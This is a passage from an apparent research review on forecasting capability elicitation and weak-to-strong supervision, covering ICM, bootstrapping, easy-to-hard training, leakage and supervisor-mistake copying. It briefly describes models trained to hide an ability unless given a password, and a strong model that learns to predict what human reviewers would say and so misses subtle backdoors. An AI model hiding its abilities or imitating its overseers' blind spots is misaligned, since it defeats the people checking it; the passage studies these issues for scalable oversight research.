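Two models with the same test scores can evidently respond differently to the same training, and a brief intervention detects some of that difference. But the method was worse at predicting whether an ability would improve or decline. With improvements and declines counted equally, the weighted sum raised accuracy from 37% to 75% for GLM, but only from 65% to 66% for Granite. It also predicted the wrong direction every time when GLM was trained on science questions, because the weights learned from other families didn't transfer. In the three families used to develop the method, errors fell only from 10.0 units to about 7.8.

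The artificial tasks were deliberately unlike the real ones, which were familiar benchmarks of school arithmetic, basic Python, science questions and yes/no reading questions. The predictions also cover only eight training steps, so the method might not work over a full training run, especially if the relevant ability emerges late.

Two further methods forecast the result of a full fine-tuning run. According to Liu and colleagues, TuneAhead (2026) combines a description of the dataset with a short standard training run to predict the final score of models based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The rectified scaling law (2024) extrapolates from fine-tuning runs on smaller amounts of data. Liu and colleagues mention no test of either method on a task far from pretraining, so their account gives no evidence of how well either works on such tasks. Both methods also require some training on the task itself,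 so they are closer to a pilot experiment than to LEEP or LogME.

### Obstacles to forecasting weak supervision

LEEP, LogME, NCE and H-score all require correct labels for the target task. On a task that people can't judge reliably, a forecaster has at most a small expert-labelled sample, and the medical-image results show how unstable a score can be with a few dozen examples. *ModelLens* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for labels by learning from 1.62 million published test results and ranking models for a new dataset from its description. However, it can only learn from tasks that someone has already scored, and it doesn't predict how a model will respond to weak labels.

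A bigger difficulty is that the scores rank models but don't predict how well each will perform. Singh and colleagues' formal requirement is that model M should score at least as high as model N exactly when M, after fine-tuning, gives the correct labels at least as high an average probability as N does. A score could meet this requirement on ten models that all fail the task. The scores are also hard to translate into accuracy. In one of You and colleagues' tests on aircraft photographs, a LogME of 0.934 corresponded to an accuracy of 82% and a LogME of 0.950 to 88%. On another task, the same values could correspond to very different accuracies.

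A forecaster usually has one strong model and wants to know how it will do on a new task. The image study closest to this situation is the test in which Agostinelli and colleagues held the model fixed and ranked tasks with equal numbers of classes. The best transferability score had an average correlation of 0.543, which is useful but far from precise. All the tasks in each ranking came from the same dataset, so they differed much less than a familiar task differs from a novel one.

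The scores also assume that fine-tuning will use correct labels, so at best they are informative about the strong ceiling rather than the weakly trained student.

### What happens with weak labels

Computing the score on the weak supervisor's labels would require no further labelling, but a high score would then mean that the strong model can easily reproduce those labels, including the wrong ones.

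For example, suppose the supervisor's labels in the four-example table are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the correct ones are 1, 0, 1, 0. The model's classes are almost useless for the real task, even though LEEP on the weak labels looks promising at −0.30.

That supervisor is right only half the time, so the next example uses a better one. Half of 1,000 programs contain backdoors, and the correct label depends entirely on how a program handles passwords. The supervisor judges programs by their function names and correctly labels 80% of those with backdoors and 80% of those without. The table compares three strong models whose internal classes track function names, password handling or both without error. The last column assumes that each strong model fits the supervisor's labels as closely as its classes allow.

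| Strong model's classes | LEEP on weak labels | LEEP on correct labels | Student's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names | 0 | −0.50 | 80% |
| Passwords | −0.50 | 0 | 100% |
| Names and passwords | 0 | 0 | 80% |

Only the second model outperforms its supervisor, and it has the worst score on the weak labels. It can't represent the supervisor's rule, and the closest rule it can represent is the correct one. The third model has a perfect score on both sets of labels but does no better than its supervisor, because it can copy the supervisor exactly, like the student in the earlier danger-score example.

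The result is different if the supervisor's mistakes are random. With 20% of labels flipped at random, a model that represents the answer perfectly would score −0.50 on the weak labels and a useless model would score −0.69. The better model still scores higher, but the gap has shrunk from 0.69 to 0.19, so sampling error is more likely to reverse the order. When Nguyen and colleagues randomly changed 15% of the labels in small five-class tasks, LEEP's correlation with fine-tuned accuracy fell from 0.762 to 0.348. It fell less, from 0.798 to 0.612, when they retrained only the last layer. Some of the decline may reflect noisier fine-tuning, since the models were also trained on the changed labels. The experiment doesn't cover systematic mistakes, which are more dangerous with a weak supervisor.

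A forecaster with a few hundred expert labels could compute a score twice on the same examples, once with the expert labels and once with the weak ones. A clearly higher score on the expert labels is encouraging, because the model's features then fit the truth better than they fit the supervisor's mistakes. If the weak labels score higher, the student will probably learn to imitate the supervisor. Two high scores are inconclusive, and two scores near chance suggest that the model doesn't represent either rule in an accessible way. Both sets of labels need about the same share of each answer for a fair comparison, since that share affects the score. This test is inferred from how the scores work, and none of the studies above tried it.

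### Calibrating a score on tasks of graded distance

To turn a score into a forecast, someone has to establish what it has meant on other tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A forecaster could do this in five steps:

1. Collect tasks with known answers that range from very familiar to very unfamiliar, using the distance measures described earlier. Ideally some would have an unfamiliar rule rather than just unusual wording.
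2. Give them all the same format, the same number of examples and the same share of yes answers. Otherwise the score may mostly reflect those differences, as LEEP did with the number of classes.
3. Compute the score for the strong model on each task, with correct labels and with weak ones.
4. Run the full weak-to-strong experiment on each task and record the accuracy of the supervisor, student and ceiling.
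5. Fit the relationship between score and student accuracy on the more familiar tasks, then test it on the least familiar ones.

The last step, testing the relationship between score and accuracy on the tasks least like those used to fit it, matters most. If the forecaster tests it on randomly chosen tasks, it may look accurate because most of them resemble the tasks used to fit it. Suppose a score that corresponds to 85% accuracy on familiar tasks corresponds to only 70% on the most distant ones. A forecast for a novel task with that score should then start from 70% or lower, with a wide margin of error.

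Such a study would need many tasks. With only 20, a measured correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true correlation from about 0.07 to 0.77. Each task requires at least three fine-tuning runs, so the calibration would take far more compute than the score saves on any single forecast. It would be worthwhile mainly for a group that expects to make many forecasts with the same model.

None of the studies discussed here calibrates a score in this way. Liu and colleagues come closest in method, since they fixed their predictions in advance and tested them on new model families, but they used the same tasks. Claßen and colleagues used targets far from everyday photographs, but they didn't grade them by distance or use weak labels. Until someone does both, a forecaster can use a transferability score to choose between strong models or to compare expert labels with weak ones, but has no tested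 way to convert it into a probability of success on an unfamiliar task.

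## Running a small elicitation experiment

A pilot runs the whole elicitation process on stand-in tasks with known answers to test how the results change as the tasks become less familiar. It measures student accuracy directly, though only on the stand-in tasks, while probes and transferability scores give only indirect evidence of that accuracy.

### Choosing stand-in tasks

A good stand-in task resembles the target task in every respect except that someone can check its answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives an example of why such a task is hard to find. Suppose the target task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly. Predicting a model's behaviour in an existing evaluation looks similar and is easy to check, but it only shows how models behave in that evaluation.

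For the backdoor task, a forecaster might use four yes/no tasks about programs, in order of increasing distance from pretraining:

1. Does this Python program print a number above 100?
2. Does this program, the same one translated into a rare language, print a number above 100?
3. Does this Python program print a number above 100 if addition comes before multiplication? The labels follow the new rule, but the prompt doesn't state it.
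4. The same question with several changed rules at once.

A script can compute every answer. The second task changes the format and the third changes the rule, so if performance drops on the third but not the second, that would suggest that unfamiliar rules cause the drop.

The pilot also needs a task on which elicitation should succeed. Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, so the ability is certainly there. *The Elicitation Game: Evaluating Capability Elicitation*, a forum post about that work, reports that fine-tuning was the best way to recover the ability without the password, and that few-shot prompting worked fairly well. If the pilot's methods fail on such a model, their failures on other tasks are weak evidence that an ability is absent. For a task with nothing to elicit, the forecaster can train on labels chosen by coin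 toss. Donoway and colleagues prove that such labels have an excess description length of zero on average, so a clearly positive value points to a mistake in the set-up.

### Fixing the measurements in advance

With balanced yes/no tasks, accuracy is the obvious measure, and the forecaster can calculate PGR from it. Prompting and unsupervised methods have no weak supervisor, so studies of them usually measure progress from the strong model's zero-shot accuracy, meaning its accuracy when the prompt contains no examples:

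share of gap recovered = (method − zero-shot) / (ceiling − zero-shot)

Suppose zero-shot accuracy is 52%, the weak supervisor scores 64%, the student scores 73% and the ceiling is 80%. The student's PGR is 0.56, but it has recovered 0.75 of the gap between zero-shot and the ceiling. The two figures aren't comparable because PGR is measured from the weak supervisor's score, not from zero-shot accuracy.

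With 1,000 test questions, a score of 73% is uncertain by about 2.8 percentage points either way. If the gap is 16 points, that alone makes PGR uncertain by about 0.17. With 4,000 questions, the uncertainty in PGR would be about 0.09.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses a set-up that suits a pilot: a base model, a labelled set of easy examples, an unlabelled set of hard examples, and a held-out test set with correct answers. Apart from the ceilings, the methods can't use the hard examples' labels or even the share of those examples that are true. A forecaster should follow the same rule when choosing prompts, learning rates and stopping points, since nobody could tune these on the real target.

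Each task needs its own supervisor, student and ceiling. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains all three in each source domain to study how weak-to-strong reward models perform when preferences shift. Testing each student on both its own stand-in task and the next one would show whether its gains carry over to a different task.

### The conditions to compare

| Condition | Labels used | What a high score suggests |
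| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot prompt | None | The model shows the ability on request |
| Few-shot prompt, random labels | A few, assigned by chance | Seeing the format was enough |
| Few-shot prompt, correct labels | A few correct ones | A handful of examples identifies the task |
| Weak supervision | Thousands of imperfect ones | Weak labels are good enough for this task |
| Easy-to-hard training | Correct ones on easy examples | The ability carries over from cases people can judge |
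| Unsupervised elicitation | None | The wanted concept is salient to the model |
| Ceiling | Correct ones, in small and large sets | The model can do the task after full training |

The few-shot prompt with random labels is easy to leave out, but it can change how you interpret all the other results. A base model may fail a zero-shot prompt simply because the prompt alone doesn't get it to answer "True" or "False".

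### Internal coherence maximization

The best-known recent method for the unsupervised condition is internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the base model, then fine-tunes the model on them. Each set gets a score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of inconsistencies

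The algorithm calculates mutual predictability by hiding each label in turn, prompting the model with all the other labelled examples, and adding up the log probabilities that the model gives to the hidden labels. An inconsistency is a pair of labels that breaks a simple rule, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. Without such rules, the algorithm could get a high score by labelling everything "true".

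For example, suppose the dataset contains the statements "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", along with the reverse of each. Consistency requires a statement and its reverse to have opposite labels. Mutual predictability then favours labelling the two original statements true, because the model assigns each of those labels a higher probability when given the other.

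The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the rest.
3. If this contradicts an existing label, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the overall score rises. If the score falls by Δ, keep it anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T).
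5. Repeat, lowering the temperature T as the search goes on.

The fourth step lets the algorithm recover from bad early labels. T starts at 10, so the algorithm initially keeps 82% of changes that lower the score by 2 points. By the thousandth step, it keeps about 21% of them. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on one task dropped only moderately.

The table shows results for Llama 3 models, with 8 billion parameters for the mathematics task and 70 billion for the others.

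| Task | Zero-shot | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on other labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging factual claims (TruthfulQA) | 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply (Alpaca) | 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

ICM's advantage over human labels on Alpaca comes partly from noise in those labels. One person labeled each training example, while the test answers came from a majority vote of four. On another task, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, ICM matched training on correct labels, with about 80% accuracy, while five human annotators averaged 60%.

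The result also depends on which mistakes the labels contain. Wen and colleagues made sets of labels as accurate as ICM's but with random errors, which gave substantially worse results. They suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task.

The researchers then used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Among the reward models, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was better on average, and on two difficult test sets it scored 66% while most of the others were close to chance. We would expect this if the human labels taught the model something it didn't already know.

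ICM can't find a preference that isn't salient to the model. Wen and colleagues generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and marked that one as better. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the request to pick the better poem points to the sun. The 70-billion-parameter model can surely recognise the word "sun", so the failure doesn't show that it lacks the ability. A few correct labels might be enough to identify the preference. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, adds that ICM can't handle long inputs, because many labelled examples must fit into the prompt. The version used for Claude 4 Sonnet avoids this by fine-tuning the model on most of the labels and having it relabel the rest.

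*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the model, where each answer's probability depends on those before it. Choosing a coherent set means preferring labels that pretraining has already made probable. The paper's proof gives the best worst-case guarantee when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generates the correct answers. A task with an unfamiliar rule probably violates this condition, because the correct labels will be improbable under the model. Unsupervised elicitation should therefore work less well on tasks less like the pretraining data, and the pilot can test this.

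### Simpler unsupervised methods

Much of ICM's success doesn't require its search algorithm. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested its components separately in 2026, using the same datasets. The table shows the ranges across GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca. The prompting column measures the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy when the model is prompted with many correct labels. The fine-tuning column measures the gap between the model's accuracy before and after fine-tuning on correct labels.

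| Method | Gap recovered by prompting | Gap recovered by fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few-shot prompts with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistent labels | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Bootstrapping starts with the model's zero-shot predictions, puts some of them into a prompt as examples, and collects better predictions, then repeats the process. Between rounds, the consistent version also corrects contradictions. For instance, if the model marks two different answers to a mathematics problem as correct, the method keeps only the one the model is more confident in.

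On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within one percentage point of few-shot prompting with correct labels, so the ability was easy to elicit. On GSM8K, random labels raised accuracy to at most about 61%, while correct labels raised it to about 68%, so the labels carried information on that task.

Poor formatting can hide part of the gain from few-shot examples with random labels. The prompts in the original ICM experiments ended with a stray space. In Llama's training text, a space on its own mostly comes before a number, so the model tended to predict numbers instead of "True" or "False". Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy a little and random few-shot accuracy more. A forecaster using the original format would have underestimated how much a few examples can elicit, even with random labels.

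Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have required correct labels to measure accuracy against. ICM also took hours to label 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter model, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

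They list three conditions that favoured all of these methods. The training sets had roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, no common feature was more salient than the truth, and every example had an objective answer. Canavan and colleagues find that performance drops significantly without these conditions. TruthfulQA had a further advantage, because its consistency rule came from the correct labels. If a model recognises one answer to a question as false, the rule can reveal that several others are false too.

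The close match with correct labels also depended on the size of the training set. With about 2,000 examples, the simple methods nearly reached the ceiling. With about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 percentage points, while the unsupervised methods mostly either didn't improve or fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger training runs taught the models something new.

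### Training on easy examples

Easy-to-hard training uses the cases people can judge. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Hase's *CHAI Presentation* reports that easy data recovered 74% of the improvement from hard data, but that this fell to 57% when the gap in difficulty was large enough.

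Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, are more pessimistic. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the answers of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(model's ability − question's difficulty))

A model has a 73% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability is one unit above the question's difficulty, and a 27% chance if it is one unit below. Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. As the gap between the training and test levels grew, accuracy eventually fell below that of the model without fine-tuning.

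The training sets were small, from about 76 examples per level in one dataset to about 1,200 in another, and the models had already learned to follow instructions, so the results might understate what easy data can elicit from a base model. Kordi and colleagues also found that questions people consider hard are often not hard for models. On the MATH dataset, for example, difficulty for models barely correlated with the number of reasoning steps. A forecaster can get reliable labels only for questions that are easy for people, but some questions that are hard for people may be easy for the model.

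The training method matters too. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 simple problems about graphs. Every method except plain fine-tuning improved performance on more complex problems, and reinforcement learning did best. Transferring a procedure to a different representation of a problem was harder than transferring it to a more complex problem, which suggests that difficulty and unfamiliarity need separate tests.

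*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that training on school arithmetic and training on very hard mathematics produced final averages less than two points apart, although a mixture of difficulties generally did better. It used on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model gives feedback on the student's own answers. The teacher must be able to judge those answers, so the result provides little evidence about tasks that no available supervisor can do.

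### Separating a latent ability from a taught one

The pattern across conditions helps to separate elicitation from teaching. The table shows invented accuracies for three tasks.

| Condition | Task A | Task B | Task C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot prompt | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| Few-shot, random labels | 74% | 51% | 50% |
| Few-shot, correct labels | 76% | 72% | 51% |
| Unsupervised elicitation | 77% | 50% | 50% |
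| Fine-tuned on 500 correct labels | 77% | 78% | 53% |
| Fine-tuned on 2,000 correct labels | 78% | 79% | 61% |
| Fine-tuned on 30,000 correct labels | 79% | 80% | 82% |

On task A, the ability is latent and salient, since showing the model the format is enough to elicit it. On task B, a few correct labels improve accuracy a lot and thousands more add little, so the ability is probably latent but not salient, and the labels are needed to pick it out from the model's other abilities. The sun poems may be another example. On task C, accuracy keeps rising with the number of labels, which suggests that the model is learning the ability from them. A forecaster who ran only the 30,000-label condition would find all three tasks about equally promising.

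Sample size can also mislead in the other direction. Donoway and colleagues describe a task that requires n separate concepts, where the model can't generalise until it has seen an example of each. If the examples are random, this takes about n × ln n of them, or a little more. With 50 concepts the expected number is 225, so a pilot with 100 examples could fail even though a somewhat larger one would succeed.

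Excess description length per training example is another check. It should fall steadily as the dataset grows if training is eliciting a capability, but it may rise at first if training is teaching one. The forecaster should score only the answer, because learning the format causes an early drop that can look like elicitation.

A forecaster who suspects that a model lacks one component of a task can test this by teaching that component separately. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching models a skill such as multiplication in advance reduced the information they needed for a related task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The forecaster can also limit how many parameters training can change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of parameters closed 95% of the gap to full fine-tuning. A task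 that needs far more trained parameters than that is a better candidate for teaching than for elicitation.

### A case in Ancient Greek

In *my unsupervised elicitation challenge* (April 2026), Daniel Filan challenged readers to get Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a beginner's exercise from his Ancient Greek textbook, filling in blanks from a list of words. They had to do this without knowing any Greek, to imitate the problem of supervising an AI on a task nobody can check.

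Opus 4.6 usually chose suitable words but got some accents wrong. Greek accents depend on the neighbouring words. For example, "γράμματα" (letters) gains a second accent before "εἰσιν" (are) and becomes "γράμματά", but many submitted answers omitted that accent.

Filan received just over 20 entries, and none that used Opus 4.6 was correct. One person spent about $100 on an automated system that reviewed its own work. According to Filan's *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, most people asked Claude to check its answers or to choose the best of many attempts, and on average this seemed to work worse than just giving it the exercise. Agreement between models was no more reliable. One reader reported that several models judged an answer "rigorously correct", but it lacked a required accent.

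There is good evidence that Opus 4.6 knew the rules. When Filan translated the passage into English and had the model translate it back, it got every accent right. It could also correct the exercise after several hints, but this is weaker evidence because Filan knew what to ask about and when to stop. One participant got Opus 4.6 to succeed without obviously giving the answer away, but that participant already knew the answer.

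Repeated sampling would have suggested that the ability was absent, since Filan says the model never produced the correct accents for some words. Given the back-translation, the ability is better described as latent. The model was familiar with the rule but not with applying it to separate words in a list. Consistent with this, Opus 4.6 correctly adjusted the accent on "ἀλλά" (but) in nearly every attempt, and Filan points out that this word almost never appears alone in real text.

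Anthropic released Opus 4.7 just over a week after the challenge began. It failed the exercise until Filan turned on its option to reason before answering, and then solved it in one attempt. This doesn't show that the ability was latent in Opus 4.6, because the newer model may have learned something new. Filan guessed that Opus 4.7 was more capable in general and perhaps split Greek text into tokens differently, but a reader who compared the two models found that they split the Greek words almost identically.

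A stronger test would give Opus 4.6 several correctly completed exercises and then a new one that depends on the same rules. Success would suggest that the model only needed to learn what the exercise required. Filan thinks the blanks might also have been filled by translating the passage into English and back, but as far as he knows, no one tried it. A reader who didn't know Greek would have found no reason in the exercise to prefer that method.

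### Plotting PGR against distance

The last step is to plot the weak-to-strong results against the distance measure chosen at the start. The figures below are invented results for the four programming tasks.

| Stand-in task | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Python | 70% | 82% | 86% | 0.75 |
| Rare language | 62% | 71% | 80% | 0.50 |
| One changed rule | 60% | 62% | 78% | 0.11 |
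| Several changed rules | 52% | 52% | 55% | Gap too small |

With 1,000 test questions per task, the drop from 0.75 to 0.50 could be noise, but the drop to 0.11 probably isn't. The high ceiling on the third task shows the model can learn the changed rule from correct labels, so the weak labels are the likely obstacle. On the fourth task, even correct labels hardly helped. The forecaster should mark that task on the plot as a failure to learn, because leaving it out would make the trend look better than it is.

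Unfamiliar tasks also tend to be harder, which could produce the same decline. Including short and long programs at every distance would help separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. If PGR falls with distance for programs of the same length and similar ceiling accuracy, difficulty is a less likely explanation. The same plot for the unsupervised and easy-to-hard conditions, with the gap measured from zero-shot accuracy, would show which method's performance drops least as tasks become less familiar.

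## Why published elicitation results may be too optimistic

Published elicitation experiments can only use tasks with known answers. If those tasks are easier to elicit than the ones people will eventually need, forecasts based on these experiments will be too optimistic. Burns and colleagues gave two reasons to expect this when they introduced weak-to-strong training. The test tasks may have appeared in their models' pretraining data, and future models may be better at copying their supervisors' mistakes.

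### Pretraining leakage

Many of the language tasks in the original experiments probably appeared in the pretraining data in some form, for instance as questions on online forums. Burns and colleagues give the example of SciQ, a set of simple science questions. A model that has read many such questions with their answers has already learned something close to the task.

A future model may acquire its most important abilities outside pretraining. Suppose reinforcement learning teaches a model to recognise backdoors that no human reviewer would notice. Its pretraining data would contain no examples of people identifying them. Burns and colleagues suggest that such abilities may be harder to elicit than those the model could have observed in text, which would make their own results too optimistic.

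There is good evidence that leakage is common. For example, Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data and found a close match for every problem in a set of basic Python exercises. How much leakage raises PGR is much less clear. In the original experiments, the language tasks had the highest PGR and probably leaked the most. But the pretraining data also included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher, in the same notation as the chess puzzles, and PGR on chess was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. Those games recorded the moves people played rather than the best moves, so they were related to the puzzles but didn't give the answers. The tasks also differ in other ways, such as the number of possible answers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of leakage.

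Burns and colleagues conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompting may work especially well on tasks the model has probably seen before. If they are right, a forecaster should be more sceptical of a high few-shot score on a well-known benchmark than of a high score from fine-tuning.

### Image models that never saw the task

Burns and colleagues tested whether weak-to-strong generalization depends on leakage by running an experiment in which leakage was impossible. The strong models were DINO networks, which are trained without labels or text to give similar outputs for different crops of the same photograph.

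The weak supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that correctly sorted 56.6% of the test photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The researchers had it label 40,000 photographs, then used those labels to train a linear probe on each DINO network's activations. PGR was 58% with the weaker DINO network and 42% with the stronger one.

This rules out the strongest version of the leakage argument, that weak labels can only elicit a task already demonstrated in the model's pretraining data. But it is weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks, because almost everything except the labels was familiar. DINO was pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Matching crops of a photograph also tends to make a network represent the main object in it, which is usually the object the ImageNet label describes. So the task probably overlapped heavily with pretraining. We have no similar reason to expect that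 predicting text makes a model represent whether a complicated plan would endanger people.

The experiment also made it hard for the student to copy its supervisor. DINO had never learned to predict how AlexNet would label an image, and a linear probe has limited ability to learn this from 40,000 labels. A language model, by contrast, is pretrained to predict what people write. The DINO result therefore doesn't address the worry that a student will copy its supervisor's mistakes.

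The exact PGR is also uncertain. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, repeated the experiment with AlexNet and the weaker DINO network and got a PGR of 74% instead of 58%. The supervisor and ceiling scores were almost the same in both studies, but PGR is noisy when these scores are only 7 or 8 points apart.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

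Suppose people label programs for backdoors and miss the subtle ones. A strong model trained on these labels could learn to predict whether a program contains a backdoor, or whether a reviewer would say it does. Predicting the reviewer's answer fits the labels better, and might be easy to learn for a model that is very good at predicting human judgements. If the model learned to do this, it would miss the same subtle backdoors as the reviewers.

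Current experiments may understate how readily a strong model copies its weak supervisor's mistakes. The supervisors are usually small language models, and the strong model's pretraining didn't specifically train it to predict their mistakes. To make copying easy, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question, giving the weak supervisor's answer and asking for the strong model's opinion. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05, although a few tasks still showed a worthwhile gain.

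That test is extreme, since a real model would have to work out what a reviewer would say instead of reading it in the prompt. In a second, less artificial experiment, the researchers trained weak supervisors on only some features of a model's activations on SciQ, while the student could use all of them. The student could reproduce its supervisor's rule exactly, and it gained little over the supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random to match the supervisors' accuracy, the student was much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

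Mistakes with a simple pattern are also easier to copy. When the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, student models learned the mistakes much faster than when the mistakes came from a weak model. This is discouraging for human supervision, because people's mistakes probably have such patterns too. For example, reviewers are likely to miss more backdoors in long programs than in short ones.

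These experiments show that most of the gain can disappear when a supervisor's mistakes are easy to copy, but not that human mistakes will be easy for future models to copy. In fact, larger students agreed with fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, even though a larger model has more capacity to fit them.

If that trend continued, weak supervision would work better with future models than it does now, but Burns and colleagues caution that the trend may hold only when the supervisor is a small model. A larger model is usually better at predicting human text, so the trend could reverse with human supervisors. The researchers propose checking this by having people with limited knowledge, such as eight-year-olds, supervise the strongest available models. The labels would then contain real human mistakes, and adults could still check the answers.

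### Supervisors trained on different data

In the original experiments, the weak supervisor learned from correct labels on half of a dataset and then labelled the other half. People supervising an unfamiliar task may have no such preparation. Jeon and colleagues compare them to a radiologist who is used to one type of scan and has to interpret images from a different machine.

In one experiment, AlexNet was trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and then used to label photographs from ImageNet-C, which adds 19 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and fog. A DINO student was trained on those labels and tested on other photographs with the same corruption. The student did worse than AlexNet on 11 of the 19 corruptions.

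The figure of 11 averages two versions of the experiment. The student fell below its supervisor on 6 corruptions with AlexNet's original weights, and on 14 when the researchers retrained AlexNet's final layer from different random starting points. The table shows accuracy on four of the corruptions in the second version, along with the results of RAVEN, Jeon and colleagues' method for reducing the problem.

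| Corruption | Supervisor | Student | Student with RAVEN | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saturated colours | 44.3% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 60.1% |
| JPEG compression | 35.7% | 35.0% | 36.3% | 53.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 4.7% | 3.9% | 4.9% | 40.1% |
| Glass blur | 9.6% | 7.8% | 8.3% | 31.8% |

The losses were at most about 2 percentage points, so training did no serious harm, but the benefit of a strong student disappeared. Some tests were also close to hopeless, such as noisy photographs, where the supervisor got about 95% of the labels wrong. JPEG compression is a fairer test, because the supervisor got more than a third of the labels right and the strong model could do much better with correct labels, but the student still gained nothing.

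Jeon and colleagues studied a different problem from pretraining leakage. They varied how well the supervisor's training data matched the task, but used the same pretrained student throughout. The ceiling was lower on corrupted photographs, so these were harder for the student too, but the experiment doesn't show how much weak-to-strong training depends on what the student saw in pretraining. An unfamiliar alignment task could involve both problems, because the people labelling it would lack experience and the model's pretraining data would lack examples. The results cover only the supervisor's lack of experience.

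The results on language tasks were better. In five tests on product reviews and medical exam questions, students trained in the ordinary way did better than their supervisors on average, with PGRs from 11% to 50%. One of these gains was tiny, from 25.7% to 26.0% on exam questions. In a test on chatbot replies, a supervisor trained to judge helpfulness had to judge harmlessness. The PGR was 22%, compared with 23% when the supervisor was trained on harmlessness data. However, the students had three times as many training examples in the test with the shift, so the comparison probably understates the harm from the shift.

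RAVEN uses several weak supervisors and learns which ones to trust:

1. Train several weak models from different random starting points.
2. Train the student only on examples where all the weak models agree, giving each model equal weight.
3. Train the student on all the examples, adjusting the weight on each weak model's labels at the same time.

Jeon and colleagues found that weak models that perform similarly on familiar data can differ a lot on unfamiliar data. By the end of training, the student they supervised usually gave the most weight to the best of them, although it was trained without ground-truth labels. The paper's explanation assumes that the weak models' combined answer is close to the best model's answer. If all the weak models miss the same kind of backdoor, their combined answer will miss it too, and reweighting them won't help.

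RAVEN students fell below their supervisors on only 2 corruptions, in the version where ordinary students did so on 14. But most gains were slight, with PGR above 10% on just two corruptions. The researchers also tried three image datasets with more natural shifts, such as wildlife photographs from different cameras. Average accuracy was 45.6% for the supervisors, 46.8% for ordinary students and 51.5% for RAVEN students with three supervisors, against a ceiling of 81.2%. The best result was on product reviews, where Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters supervised Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. RAVEN raised PGR there from 11% to 75%, an improvement of 2.5 percentage points in accuracy.

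### When truth isn't the most salient feature

Methods that use no labels on the target task can also fail by eliciting the wrong concept. Canavan and colleagues tested this on datasets that each lack one of the conditions that favoured earlier methods. They studied prompting and linear probes on Llama 3.1 base models, which had to answer without reasoning first.

One of the methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS), added "yes" and "no" to the same question and looked for a direction in the model's activations that gave the two versions confident, opposite scores. An easy-to-hard method trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it would also detect truth in harder statements.

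The first set of tests added features that might be more salient than truth. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. When the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one of the answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2.

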